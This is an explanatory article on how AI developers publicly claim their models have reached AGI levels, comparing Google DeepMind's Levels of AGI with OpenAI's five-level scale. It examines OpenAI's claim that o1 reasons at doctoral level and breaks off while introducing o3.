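# Public claims by AI developers that their models have reached a given AGI level

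## What a level claim is and which scales are used

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). He left users to decide whether Astra itself met the definition, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026).

AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Since 2023, AI developers have made many public statements about how close their models are to it. Some are about AGI itself, and others name a stage on the way, such as "Emerging AGI", "reasoner" or "agent". A level claim is a public statement by a developer or its executive that a model has reached a named level or AGI itself. To assess one, a listener needs a scale, which is an ordered set of named levels, and a criterion,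 which is the condition a model must meet to reach a level.

The term AGI came long before any such scale. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 article on military technologies for systems that would rival the human brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*). By 2023 definitions differed so much that people could disagree in good faith about whether AGI had arrived. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compared nine of them in *Position*, the paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI". One was Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Chatbots already passed some versions of it. Another was Gary Marcus's set of five tasks, which included cooking in an arbitrary kitchen. Blaise Agüera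 y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the chatbots of mid-2023 were already AGI because they could handle so many topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth is not enough if a model can do mathematics but does not reliably get it right.

### Google DeepMind's scale

That answer shaped the scale that Morris and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, posted in November 2023. It rates a system on performance, which is how well the system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. A narrow system does one clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general system covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or asking for help when needed.

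| Level | Performance required | Name if the system is general | Narrow examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | none | General Non-AI | calculator software |
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Emerging AGI | simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Competent AGI | Siri, Alexa |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Expert AGI | the grammar checker Grammarly |
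| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Exceptional AGI | the Go program AlphaGo |
| 5. Superhuman | better than all humans | Artificial superintelligence | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures |

The fourth level bore the name "Virtuoso" until a later version of the paper changed it.

From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question. A model's English prose, for example, is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. The step from Emerging to Competent is therefore larger than it looks from the numbering, because Emerging is defined by comparison with someone who lacks the skill, and Competent by comparison with the median person who has it.

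A general rating also sets a minimum level of performance across most cognitive tasks. A Competent AGI, for example, must reach at least the 50th percentile on most of them, and excelling at a few does not make up for weakness at the rest. Morris and colleagues therefore rated the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging AGI, even though they judged them Competent at short essays and simple coding.

Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) for their scale, and they left open which tasks should count and whether any should be compulsory. They expected that a system would have to pass a very high share of the tasks, but probably not all of them, and declined to give a figure. A claim that a system is an AGI at a given level is therefore easier to refute than to prove. A critic needs only to find some tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot,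 while a developer would need a broad test that nobody had built. Morris and colleagues described their own placement of example systems on the scale as approximate.

A developer can claim a level on the scale by demonstrating a model's ability in the laboratory, even if the model has never replaced a worker. The scale also has only two values for generality. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticized that split and proposed five degrees instead, according to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026). This matters for level claims because today's models differ a good deal in the range of tasks they can do, and the word "general" hides the difference.

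### OpenAI's definition and its five levels

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than the general meaning of the term, because the system must work largely on its own and must outperform people, while many other definitions only require it to match them. The charter does not specify which people, though, and beating the best accountant is harder than beating the average one. Morris and colleagues placed this definition at their level 4, Exceptional AGI. They liked that economic value can be measured. They objected that some signs of intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear price, and that a system creates economic value only once someone deploys it, which law or public opinion may prevent.

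OpenAI has not always described AGI in the same words. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, a page on its website, describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work or autonomy. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a statement by chief executive Sam Altman, repeats the company's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity but does not define the term.

OpenAI's five levels came later. Its leaders presented them to employees at a company meeting on July 9, 2024, and the press reported them two days afterwards, according to the news site PYMNTS. Two versions of the wording became public. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists the short definitions from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg had reproduced. The Bloomberg article, *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving*, describes several of the levels more fully.

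| Level | Short definition | Fuller description |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | AI with conversational language | AI that can converse with people |
| 2. Reasoners | human-level problem-solving | basic problem-solving as good as that of a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3. Agents | systems that can take actions | systems that can spend several days taking actions for a user |
| 4. Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | AI that can come up with new innovations |
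| 5. Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | the same |

For some levels, the fuller description is harder to meet than the short definition. A program that books one restaurant table takes an action, so it meets the short definition of an Agent, but not the fuller one, which requires several days of work. Similarly, helping an inventor is easier than inventing. Even the fuller description of a Reasoner is open to argument, because "basic" problems suggest a low standard while a doctorate suggests a high one, and a doctorate in one field is little help with problems in another.

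An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the scale and told Bloomberg that the company believed it was at level 1 and close to reaching level 2. OpenAI planned to share the levels with investors and others outside the company. But it released no paper comparable to Google DeepMind's, and the reported scale included no test, pass mark or named judge. Executives and other senior leaders had drawn up the scale and might still change it after hearing from employees, investors and the board.

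The list also omits AGI, which left OpenAI free to decide later which level would count as AGI. In the Fortune article *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, Goldman (2024) wondered whether AGI would arrive with Organizations, with Innovators or at a sixth level not yet announced. In a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Altman predicted that people would probably not agree even on the year AGI arrived.

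### One model, two ranks

Both scales have numbered levels and compare machines with people, but they measure different things, so a level on one does not translate into a level on the other. Google DeepMind defines its levels by the share of skilled people a system outperforms and the breadth of tasks on which it does so. OpenAI defines its levels by the kind of work a system does, from conversation through problem-solving and independent action to invention and running an organization.

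A model might solve science problems as well as someone with a doctorate but still blunder at many everyday tasks that a practised adult would get right. It would be a Reasoner (level 2) on OpenAI's scale but only an Emerging AGI (level 1) on Google DeepMind's, because DeepMind's rating depends on performance at most tasks, not the best ones. If its developer then connected it to a web browser and let it work on a user's errands for several days, it would become an Agent (level 3) on OpenAI's scale, even though its standing against skilled adults on most tasks may not have changed. Conversely, a model that equals the median skilled adult at nearly everything, but only answers one question at a time, would be a Competent AGI on DeepMind's scale and no more than a Reasoner on OpenAI's.

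A claim to have reached "level 2" is almost meaningless unless the developer names the scale. Level 2 is one step above a chatbot on OpenAI's scale, but on Google DeepMind's it is Competent AGI, which Morris and colleagues considered the best match for many earlier definitions of AGI.

The two companies also use the word "agent" differently. The Google DeepMind paper has a second scale, for autonomy alone, which runs from "No AI" through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. Axios overlooked this scale when it remarked that neither company's five levels refer to AI acting on its own initiative. An agent, the top level of the autonomy scale, is fully autonomous AI, which Morris and colleagues expected to become feasible only with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. OpenAI put Agents in the middle of its list. Someone who knows only the Google DeepMind paper could therefore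 take an announcement of "agents" for a far bolder claim than OpenAI's wording supports.

OpenAI's criteria, as reported, also don't require a system to handle a wide range of tasks. AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of proteins, but it aids invention, so it could qualify as an Innovator under OpenAI's short definition. Google DeepMind's scale places it at the highest performance level but classes it as narrow AI.

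### Four questions to put to a claim

Since the same words can carry such different meanings, a level claim becomes checkable only with answers to four questions:

1. Which criterion applies?
2. What evidence does the speaker offer?
3. Who judges whether the model has met the criterion?
4. What would a false claim cost the speaker?

A listener often has to work out whether the speaker's criterion is a published definition, one of two competing wordings, or a private sense of the term. For instance, OpenAI's later statement that its models reason at doctoral level relies on the fuller description of a Reasoner.

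The most detailed standard of evidence comes from Google DeepMind's follow-up to its scale. Burnell and colleagues, who complain that the lack of a clear framework "fuels subjective claims", divide general intelligence into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose testing each faculty with tasks that developers have kept out of the model's training, giving people the same tasks under the same conditions, and having an independent party audit the tasks and results. This would produce a profile of the model's strengths and weaknesses. A model that scored below the human median on a single faculty would show a significant weakness, and even one in the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions.

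Google DeepMind's 2023 scale compares a model with adults who already have the skill being tested, while its other standard uses a sample of ordinary adults with at least an upper secondary education. Many ordinary adults have never written code, so the claim that a model codes "better than the median human" can be true by the other standard and false by the 2023 scale.

Evidence also depends on the harness, the software around a model in a test, such as its tools and memory. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system because that is what people use. They concede that the intelligence credited to a model then varies with its harness, much as a person might seem cleverer with a calculator. OpenAI's criterion for a Reasoner compares the model with a human who has no tools, but does not specify whether the model may use them.

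The companies have mostly done the judging themselves. Google DeepMind's researchers rated Google's chatbot Bard alongside its rivals, and OpenAI's executives told their staff which level OpenAI had reached. Newer proposals still don't settle who should judge. In November 2026 Altman and Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the common measure. Such a score would be harder to interpret loosely than a word like "reasoner". But as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, their post did not say where the first limit should be or who would check compliance.

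A false claim may lead to a lost contract, a lawsuit or just embarrassment, and these consequences can change while the claim stays the same. Until April 2026, money and rights in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft depended on whether AGI had been reached. When a reporter asked at the Astra briefing whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that using the word for marketing now had no downside. This is slightly overstated, because customers disappointed by a model may trust the next announcement less, although a loss of trust is slower and less definite than a loss under a contract.

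### Level inflation and informational value

Level inflation means granting a model a level whose stated criterion it does not meet, or loosening the criterion so that a model meets it sooner. If a company first required an Agent to work independently for several days and later accepted a few minutes, that would be inflation, even if every model it called an Agent met the new standard. Changing only the wording is not inflation, as when Google DeepMind's researchers replaced "Virtuoso" with "Exceptional" but kept the threshold at the 99th percentile.

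The informational value of a claim is how much it should change a listener's belief. This depends on how much more likely the speaker is to make the claim when it is true than when it is false. If a company announced a new level with every major release, whatever the model could do, its announcements would give listeners no reason to change their minds. An announcement would deserve much more weight if the company stood to lose a great deal by being wrong and let outsiders check the claim.

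An inflated level claim can still be informative. If a developer consistently overrates its models, people who know this can learn from its claim that a model takes actions, without assuming that it can work alone for days. An accurate claim can also be uninformative. When OpenAI told its staff in July 2024 that it was at level 1, conversational AI, they learned nothing that a ChatGPT user did not already know. OpenAI's belief that it was on the cusp of level 2 was potentially news, but Goldman pointed out that this position suited the company well, since it appeared neither to lag behind its rivals nor to leap ahead unnecessarily. Listeners had to allow for the possibility that OpenAI would have found the claim convenient whether or not it was true.

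## Google DeepMind rates 2023 chatbots as Emerging AGI

Google DeepMind's researchers were the first to rate models on their AGI scale, in the paper that introduced it. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) includes a table of example systems for each level. In November 2023, the entry for Emerging AGI listed OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2, according to a copy on the blog Zbigatron. A revision of January 5, 2024 added Gemini, which Google had announced a month earlier. The September 2025 version still lists only these four.

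The entries for Competent AGI and every general level above it read "not yet achieved". Morris and colleagues applied this rating only to public systems, so it did not cover unreleased models.

### A rating without a test

Morris and colleagues had no benchmark to apply, so they relied on descriptions in the literature and on experience of using the systems. They judged the chatbots Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, and therefore rated them Emerging overall.

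Ratings based on judgement can depart from the stated criterion. Morris and colleagues also rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, a level that requires a system to match the 90th percentile of adults who have the skill. They chose this rating because DALL-E 2 makes better pictures than most people can draw. But most people draw badly, so beating them does not show that it would beat nine in ten people who draw well. Morris and colleagues added that DALL-E 2 might be only Competent in practice, because many users could not write the prompts that produced its best images.

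*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 paper on how to settle disputes over AGI claims, credits the scale with making generality explicit. It also finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail, and that the choice of benchmarks, the certification of results and any revision of the levels remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the scale. The laboratory's parent company, Google, had its own chatbot, Bard, in the table. The rating suited Google by putting Bard on a par with ChatGPT, but it also placed Bard no higher than the lowest level of AGI. A wrong rating would have caused Google little more than embarrassment.

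Morris and colleagues' table lists language models, as general systems, under Emerging AGI. It also lists them under Competent Narrow AI, but only for a subset of tasks such as short essays. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) misreports the rating, saying that Morris and colleagues placed current systems at "Competent" narrow AI and at no level of genuine AGI.

### How the choice of tasks decides the level

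The table below compares a typical chatbot of 2023 with an adult who has no special training. Several entries come from Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an October 2023 essay that praised the chatbots' range but listed their flaws. The video task comes from Shane Legg, a co-author of the levels paper, who said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that tests for language models left it out.

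| Task | Chatbot of 2023 | Untrained adult | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a short essay | about as well as the median skilled adult | weakly | chatbot |
| Write a simple program | about as well as the median skilled adult | not at all | chatbot |
| Translate between two foreign languages | usually well | not at all | chatbot |
| Do simple arithmetic | with some mistakes | reliably, with pencil and paper | adult |
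| Name court cases on a point of law | invents some of them | looks them up or admits ignorance | adult |
| Follow a live video | not at all | easily | adult |
| Learn a skill today and use it next week | forgets it when the conversation ends | with some practice | adult |

The chatbot beats the untrained adult on each of the first three tasks and reaches the Competent standard on the first two. Across all seven tasks it wins only three, fewer than half, so a strict judge could deny it even the Emerging level. If the test included a few more writing tasks, such as summaries, stories and replies to customers, the same chatbot would win a majority again.

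The result also depends on who the chatbot is compared with. Almost every adult can add, so it is hard to say who should count as "unskilled" in the arithmetic row. The chatbot would do better than someone who never learned to add in that row as well.

Morris and colleagues recognized much of this difficulty and were wary of existing benchmarks. Tests that a computer can score easily may miss the skills people value, and a psychological test designed for people may measure something different in a machine. They preferred realistic, open-ended tasks, even if people had to grade the answers. They also wanted testers to keep adding tasks, since no fixed list could cover everything a general system might do. It was also an open question whether the people in the comparison should have tools. They suggested that the fair comparison for a self-driving car might be a driver with modern safety aids.

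### Why the first level is so low

Morris and colleagues wanted to mark stages on the way to AGI, as the car industry does with its levels of driving automation. Those levels let regulators and manufacturers discuss partly automated cars without first agreeing on what counts as a self-driving car. A low first level of AGI likewise gives policymakers a name for systems that already pose risks. The researchers associate Emerging AGI with the use of AI as a consultant, for example to summarize documents, and warn that users may trust it too much or be targeted for manipulation. They associate most concerns about extreme risks with the top two levels.

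Rival definitions of AGI can also fit at different levels of the scale. Morris and colleagues placed the definition used by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig at Emerging AGI and Legg's at Competent AGI.

The rating does not help anyone choose between ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini, because all four share the same level. The step up to Competent is also so large that a model can improve a great deal and still be rated Emerging.

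The Emerging AGI level is useful for separating general systems from narrow ones. SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971, has the same performance level as the chatbots but counts as narrow. This distinction was somewhat informative in 2023, when general chatbots were new to most people. Once every large developer had one, calling another chatbot Emerging AGI added almost no information. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed five degrees of generality, which *Defining AI Agents* describes as based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. These degrees could separate some of the models that share the Emerging AGI rating.

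### The claim that AGI was already here

Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Norvig, a former director of research there, went much further, arguing that the same generation of chatbots had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They predicted that decades later people would see these models as the first true AGIs, just as people now see ENIAC, built in 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but programmers could use it for kinds of work that earlier machines could not do.

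Agüera y Arcas and Norvig base their case on the models' breadth. The models could discuss any topic people had written about online, do jobs from summarizing to customer support, and converse in dozens of languages. Some handled images or sound as well as text. They could also attempt a task they hadn't been trained for, after seeing a few examples or just a description in the prompt. One of the essay's examples is a request for "equiantonyms", defined in the prompt as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. They considered this ability, called in-context learning, especially important. Earlier systems could do only what their engineers had planned, even when trained on many tasks at once.

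They admitted that the models invented citations and made simple arithmetic mistakes, but thought that fixing every flaw would require superintelligence, since people have flaws too. However, they also wrote that the models were competent at "pretty much any information task" that people can do, describe in words and score. That includes simple arithmetic, so the arithmetic mistakes weaken their defence.

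They also did not offer test results as proof. They distrusted professional exams because a person who passes a law exam can usually do much of a lawyer's other work, whereas a model may pass because its developer tuned it to the questions. They expected better tests to come. Their claim, like Google DeepMind's more modest one, was therefore a judgement about publicly available systems.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected it a week later in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023). He compared it with the belief, apparently held by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in the 1960s, that computer vision could be solved in a single summer. Marcus's definition of AGI requires reliability comparable to a person's, which a chatbot that invents court cases lacks.

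Everyone in this dispute accepted that the chatbots were broad and unreliable, but they disagreed about whether breadth alone deserves the name AGI. Legg, who co-wrote the rating, gave a stricter definition on the podcast than the name "Emerging AGI" suggests. He counts a machine as an AGI once people who make some effort can no longer find a cognitive task on which it falls below human performance. The chatbots of 2023 clearly failed that test, so Legg would not have accepted "Emerging AGI" as a claim that AGI had arrived.

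### Ten abilities instead of one level

The framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026, with Morris and Legg again among the authors, replaces the single level with a separate score for each of ten faculties. Eight of them are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking
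- executive functions, such as planning and self-restraint

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these at once.

A system's score on a faculty is the share of people it beats on the same tasks, so a model might score 95% at reasoning and 20% at learning. The proposal has no formula for turning the ten scores into one level.

This would solve part of the problem in the table of seven tasks. The chatbot's essays would count towards generation, its invented court cases towards memory or metacognition, and its failure to retain a new skill towards learning. A developer could not leave out learning altogether or offset a poor score in it with fluent writing. But testers would still have to choose tasks within each faculty. A history quiz, for example, does not test memory if the model can search the internet. Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend using several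 formats for each faculty and including tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. They also want testers to report how uncertain each score is, partly because a model's results on the same task can vary widely between attempts.

Some readers have taken the proposal as a new definition of AGI. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*, reported that a model would have to match the median person on all ten faculties to qualify. Burnell and colleagues come close to making this a necessary condition, because they write that a system lagging behind people on any faculty would lack the generality of human intelligence. They do not say that meeting this condition would be enough, only that a system that met it would probably perform well in many real-world settings.

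The paper does not rate any real models, and its three example profiles describe imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks inadequate, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When Google announced the framework, Burnell and a colleague invited outsiders to design tests for those four faculties and for executive functions, with $200,000 in prizes.

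### Newer models, measured but not rated

Google DeepMind staff have since compared newer models with people, without assigning the models an AGI level. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), Morris, Dan Altman and colleagues studied how unevenly models perform across tasks. As an illustration, they used AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. For each test, they subtracted the human average from the model's score and divided the result by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary.

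| | Mathematics, out of 15 | Distance from human average | Visual puzzles | Distance from human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 0 | 64.2% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | +1.99 | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | +2.29 | 75% | +0.47 |

If human scores follow a bell curve, Gemini 2.5 Pro was in about the top 3% at mathematics and the bottom 16% at the puzzles. On the 2023 scale, that would make it Expert at mathematics and below Competent at the puzzles. The same calculation puts Gemini 3 Pro just below the 99th percentile at mathematics and at about the 68th at the puzzles. If both human samples count as skilled adults, it would be at least Competent at both. Someone who accepted these two tests as a full measure of general ability could now claim that Gemini 3 Pro is a Competent AGI. The paper does not make this claim or endorse the choice of tests.

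Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has also given unevenness as a reason for not calling existing models AGI. In an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he described the models of the time as very strong in some areas but "surprisingly weak and flawed" in others, and said they were lacking in reasoning, planning and long-term memory.

The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes another scale that Legg has adopted, with three stages: minimal AGI, full AGI and superintelligence. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, which is closer to Competent AGI than to Emerging AGI. Full AGI also covers exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories. Legg's forecast, made in late 2025, implies that models had not yet reached minimal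 AGI, although the 2023 scale had rated their predecessors as Emerging AGI, its first level, two years earlier.

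## OpenAI says its models reason at doctoral level

The claim that OpenAI's models reason as well as people with doctorates began as a forecast. At the July 9, 2024 staff meeting, executives said the company was close to level 2, Reasoners, and demonstrated a research project built on GPT-4. According to an extract on OODA Loop, a person familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that OpenAI thought the project showed some new skills that rose to human-like reasoning. A spokesperson said only that the company was always testing new capabilities.

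Twelve weeks later, Altman said that OpenAI had "clearly" reached level 2, which reportedly requires a model to solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools. By then OpenAI could show that its new model, o1, beat people with doctorates on a hard science exam, but o1 also failed at problems that don't require a degree.

### From "on the cusp" to "clearly"

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its o1 model, on September 12, 2024, and the full model on December 5. Before answering, o1 writes a long "chain of thought" in which it breaks the problem into steps, tries different approaches and corrects its mistakes. Earlier chatbots began to answer at once.

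Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* explained why reasoning at this level had been hard to achieve. A model with a 2% chance of error at each step completes 50 steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time. To address this, OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right final answer, so that it learns to recover from errors on the way. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, and OpenAI concentrated on mathematics and programming. The article found o1 no better than its rivals at reasoning about language.

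OpenAI's statements about level 2 grew firmer during the autumn:

| Date in 2024 | Occasion | Statement about level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | OpenAI staff meeting | the company is "on the cusp" of it |
| September 18 | T-Mobile investor event, San Francisco | o1 is taking OpenAI to the beginning of it |
| October 1 | OpenAI's DevDay, San Francisco | "we clearly got to level two" with o1 |
| November 8 (date of publication) | Y Combinator interview | "We think we got there earlier this year with the O1 release" |

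OpenAI released no stronger reasoning model between the second statement and the third. At the T-Mobile event, Altman compared o1 with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and promised big improvements, according to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024). He had called o1 "still flawed, still limited" when he unveiled it the week before. McKay's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path* listed Reasoners as only "emerging" with o1. The Rundown AI newsletter left out these caveats and told readers that Altman had "just confirmed" level 2.

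At DevDay, OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, asked Altman on stage how close the company was to AGI. OpenAI had invited no media and streamed nothing, according to the developer Simon Willison, so the first transcripts relied on poor recordings. In Latent Space's *DevDay 2024*, Altman supports the level 2 claim by saying that o1 can do impressive "Python tasks". The transcript of *OpenAI: 'We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning'*, a video by the maker of a reasoning test, instead has "cognitive tasks", which covers far more than programming. Altman cited no test result in either version. He added that o1 did not feel like AGI "in a few important ways", but did not list them.

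He was more specific in the Y Combinator interview, where he called o1 very smart at a closed, well-defined task in a certain area, according to the transcript on VoiceTube. Exam questions fit that description well, but it is a much smaller claim than "human-level problem-solving", the short definition of a Reasoner.

Only Altman judged whether o1 had reached level 2, and he had reasons to say it had. He was at the T-Mobile event to promote a new customer-service partnership, and he made the DevDay remark the same week a funding round valued OpenAI at $157 billion. A mistaken claim would have done him little harm, because nothing in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft was known to depend on reaching that level.

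### The evidence at the launch

OpenAI's main evidence for doctoral-level reasoning was o1's results on a test called GPQA Diamond, which it reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of the model. GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) tests expertise in physics, chemistry and biology with questions meant to be hard to answer by searching the web. Diamond is its hardest set.

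OpenAI recruited experts with doctorates to answer the same questions. The experts scored just under 70%, according to a report in Nature that Human Progress excerpted. o1 scored 77.3% with one attempt at each question, and 78.0% when it made 64 attempts and gave its most common answer. OpenAI called it the first model to beat human experts on this test. The announcement does not state how many experts there were, how OpenAI chose them or what conditions they worked under. The conditions matter because the criterion for a Reasoner specifies a person without tools.

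The scores by subject, with one attempt per question, were uneven:

| | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| Biology | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% |
| All questions | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |

o1's lead over the experts came from physics. In biology it was about level with their overall average, and in chemistry it was below. This does not prove that chemists would beat o1 at chemistry, because OpenAI published no expert scores by subject and the chemistry questions may simply be harder. It does mean that the "PhD-level accuracy" OpenAI announced for three sciences was an average, and one of the three had raised it a great deal.

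OpenAI wrote that the result showed only that o1 was better than a person with a doctorate at some problems that such a person should be able to solve, not that it was more capable "in all respects". It also reported that human graders preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not in some language tasks.

Altman was less careful about which model he was describing. Axios' *Sam Altman: AI's next great leaps forward* (2024) reports that he said in late September that anyone on the internet could now use a tool better at mathematics than all but the top few hundred students in the United States. That ranking came from the 15-question AIME competition. The full o1 produced 1,000 answers to each question and a scoring program picked among them, which gave 13.9 correct answers. With one attempt at each question, o1 averaged 11.1. The public did not yet have o1,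 only o1-preview, which averaged 6.7. Altman also compared the tool with upper-echelon programmers. In simulated programming contests, o1 did better than 89% of human competitors, but o1-preview did better than only 62%.

### Simple problems that o1 got wrong

Understanding AI's journalist found it hard to stump o1-preview. In 35 seconds, the model seated 15 wedding guests at five tables while respecting a long list of dislikes, a puzzle GPT-4o had failed to solve. But it failed a navigation puzzle set on a small grid of streets. One closure forced the driver south to F Street, and another blocked the way back north on Fourth and Fifth, so the driver had to continue to Sixth Street, go north and come back. The model's route went up Fourth Street, through the closure.

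o1-preview did even worse at chess. In one position, Black could take the white queen with a pawn without losing anything in return, and GPT-4o recommended that move. o1-preview recommended capturing a piece that did not exist. The journalist suspected that GPT-4o was repeating familiar patterns of moves, while o1 tried to work out where the pieces stood and lost track of them.

o1-preview also became unreliable when a problem had too many steps. In a story about people moving marbles between jars, it could keep count for up to 200 steps but made many mistakes at 250, even though each step was trivial and the whole story was well within the amount of text the model could take in.

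McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested this kind of reliability more systematically. One task was to decode a shift cipher, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same whatever the message says, yet o1-preview decoded 92% of messages correctly when the answer was highly probable text and only 47% when it was very improbable. McCoy and colleagues had found the same pattern in earlier models and traced it to their training, which consists largely of predicting the next word. o1-preview also generated more "thinking" text when the answer was improbable.

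The same experiments showed progress over earlier models, which were far better at common tasks than at rare variants, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. o1-preview got 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one. A difference reappeared only when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder, for example by asking the model to sort words that all began with the same letter.

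The widest gap between o1 and ordinary people appeared on SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test of more than 200 questions about space, time, social situations and verbal tricks. The questions require no more than high-school knowledge. Nine people averaged 83.7%, while o1-preview scored 41.7% and the full o1 scored no higher. The human average is rough because the participants answered only some of the questions, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. Trick questions also make a model look weaker than it is in ordinary use, but these flaws are unlikely to account for a gap of 42 points.

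### What counts as basic problem-solving

Whether o1 met the criterion depends on how one reads it:

| Meaning of "basic problem-solving" | Evidence | Did o1 meet the criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering science exam questions | about 78% on GPQA Diamond, against just under 70% for experts | yes |
| Doing so in each science | strong in physics, weaker in biology and chemistry, no expert scores to compare | unclear |
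| Carrying out a simple procedure reliably | 47% to 92% on the cipher, depending on the message | probably not |
| Reasoning about everyday situations | about 40% on SimpleBench, against 83.7% for people | no |

A person who can answer graduate-level physics questions can almost certainly also find a way around a closed street, so an examiner has no need to test for it. That inference fails for o1. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had raised the same worry about models that pass law exams.

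The word "basic" is hard to reconcile with the exam reading, because GPQA Diamond is not a basic test. If "basic" refers to problems that any capable adult can solve without special knowledge, then o1 fell short, and calling it a Reasoner overstated its level. On SciCode, which tests models on writing code for real research problems, o1-preview solved only 7.7%. That score doesn't count against calling o1 a Reasoner, because research is not basic problem-solving, even though a doctorate trains people to do it. The maker of SimpleBench thought that SciCode belonged nearer to level 4.

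He was nevertheless inclined to accept Altman's claim. He argued that it had become easier to write a reasoning problem that o1 passes and an educated adult fails than the reverse, even though his own test was an example of the reverse. He also pointed out that people make embarrassing mistakes too. This is a fair defence of the claim under the short definition, "human-level problem-solving", but a weaker one under the fuller definition, because an average educated adult is easier to outperform than someone with a doctorate. Counting the problems that only one side solves also ignores how basic those problems are.

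In July 2024, before OpenAI released o1, journalists at Axios warned that "reasoning" and "human-level problem solving" might be as hard to define as AGI, and that AI companies might just be moving their "hand-waving" from one set of words to another.

The order of the names is also open to question. Plenty of people without a doctorate work unsupervised for days, so a system might become an Agent without first being a Reasoner. Altman said at the T-Mobile event that level 2 would make level 3 possible fairly quickly, and Weil said at DevDay that a model that reasons can break a hard problem into simpler ones and act on them. These remarks support the order as a plan for building products, but they do not show that the levels measure increasing amounts of one thing.

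In October 2024, the level 2 claim gave listeners little information beyond the scores OpenAI had already published, which showed where o1 was strong and by how much. The label fit the physics result but obscured the others.

### o3 and the denial that OpenAI had built AGI

OpenAI announced a successor, o3, on December 20, 2024. Its most striking result was on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, which test how well a system learns a new rule from a few examples. The puzzles need no specialist knowledge, so this result was better evidence of everyday problem-solving than a GPQA score.

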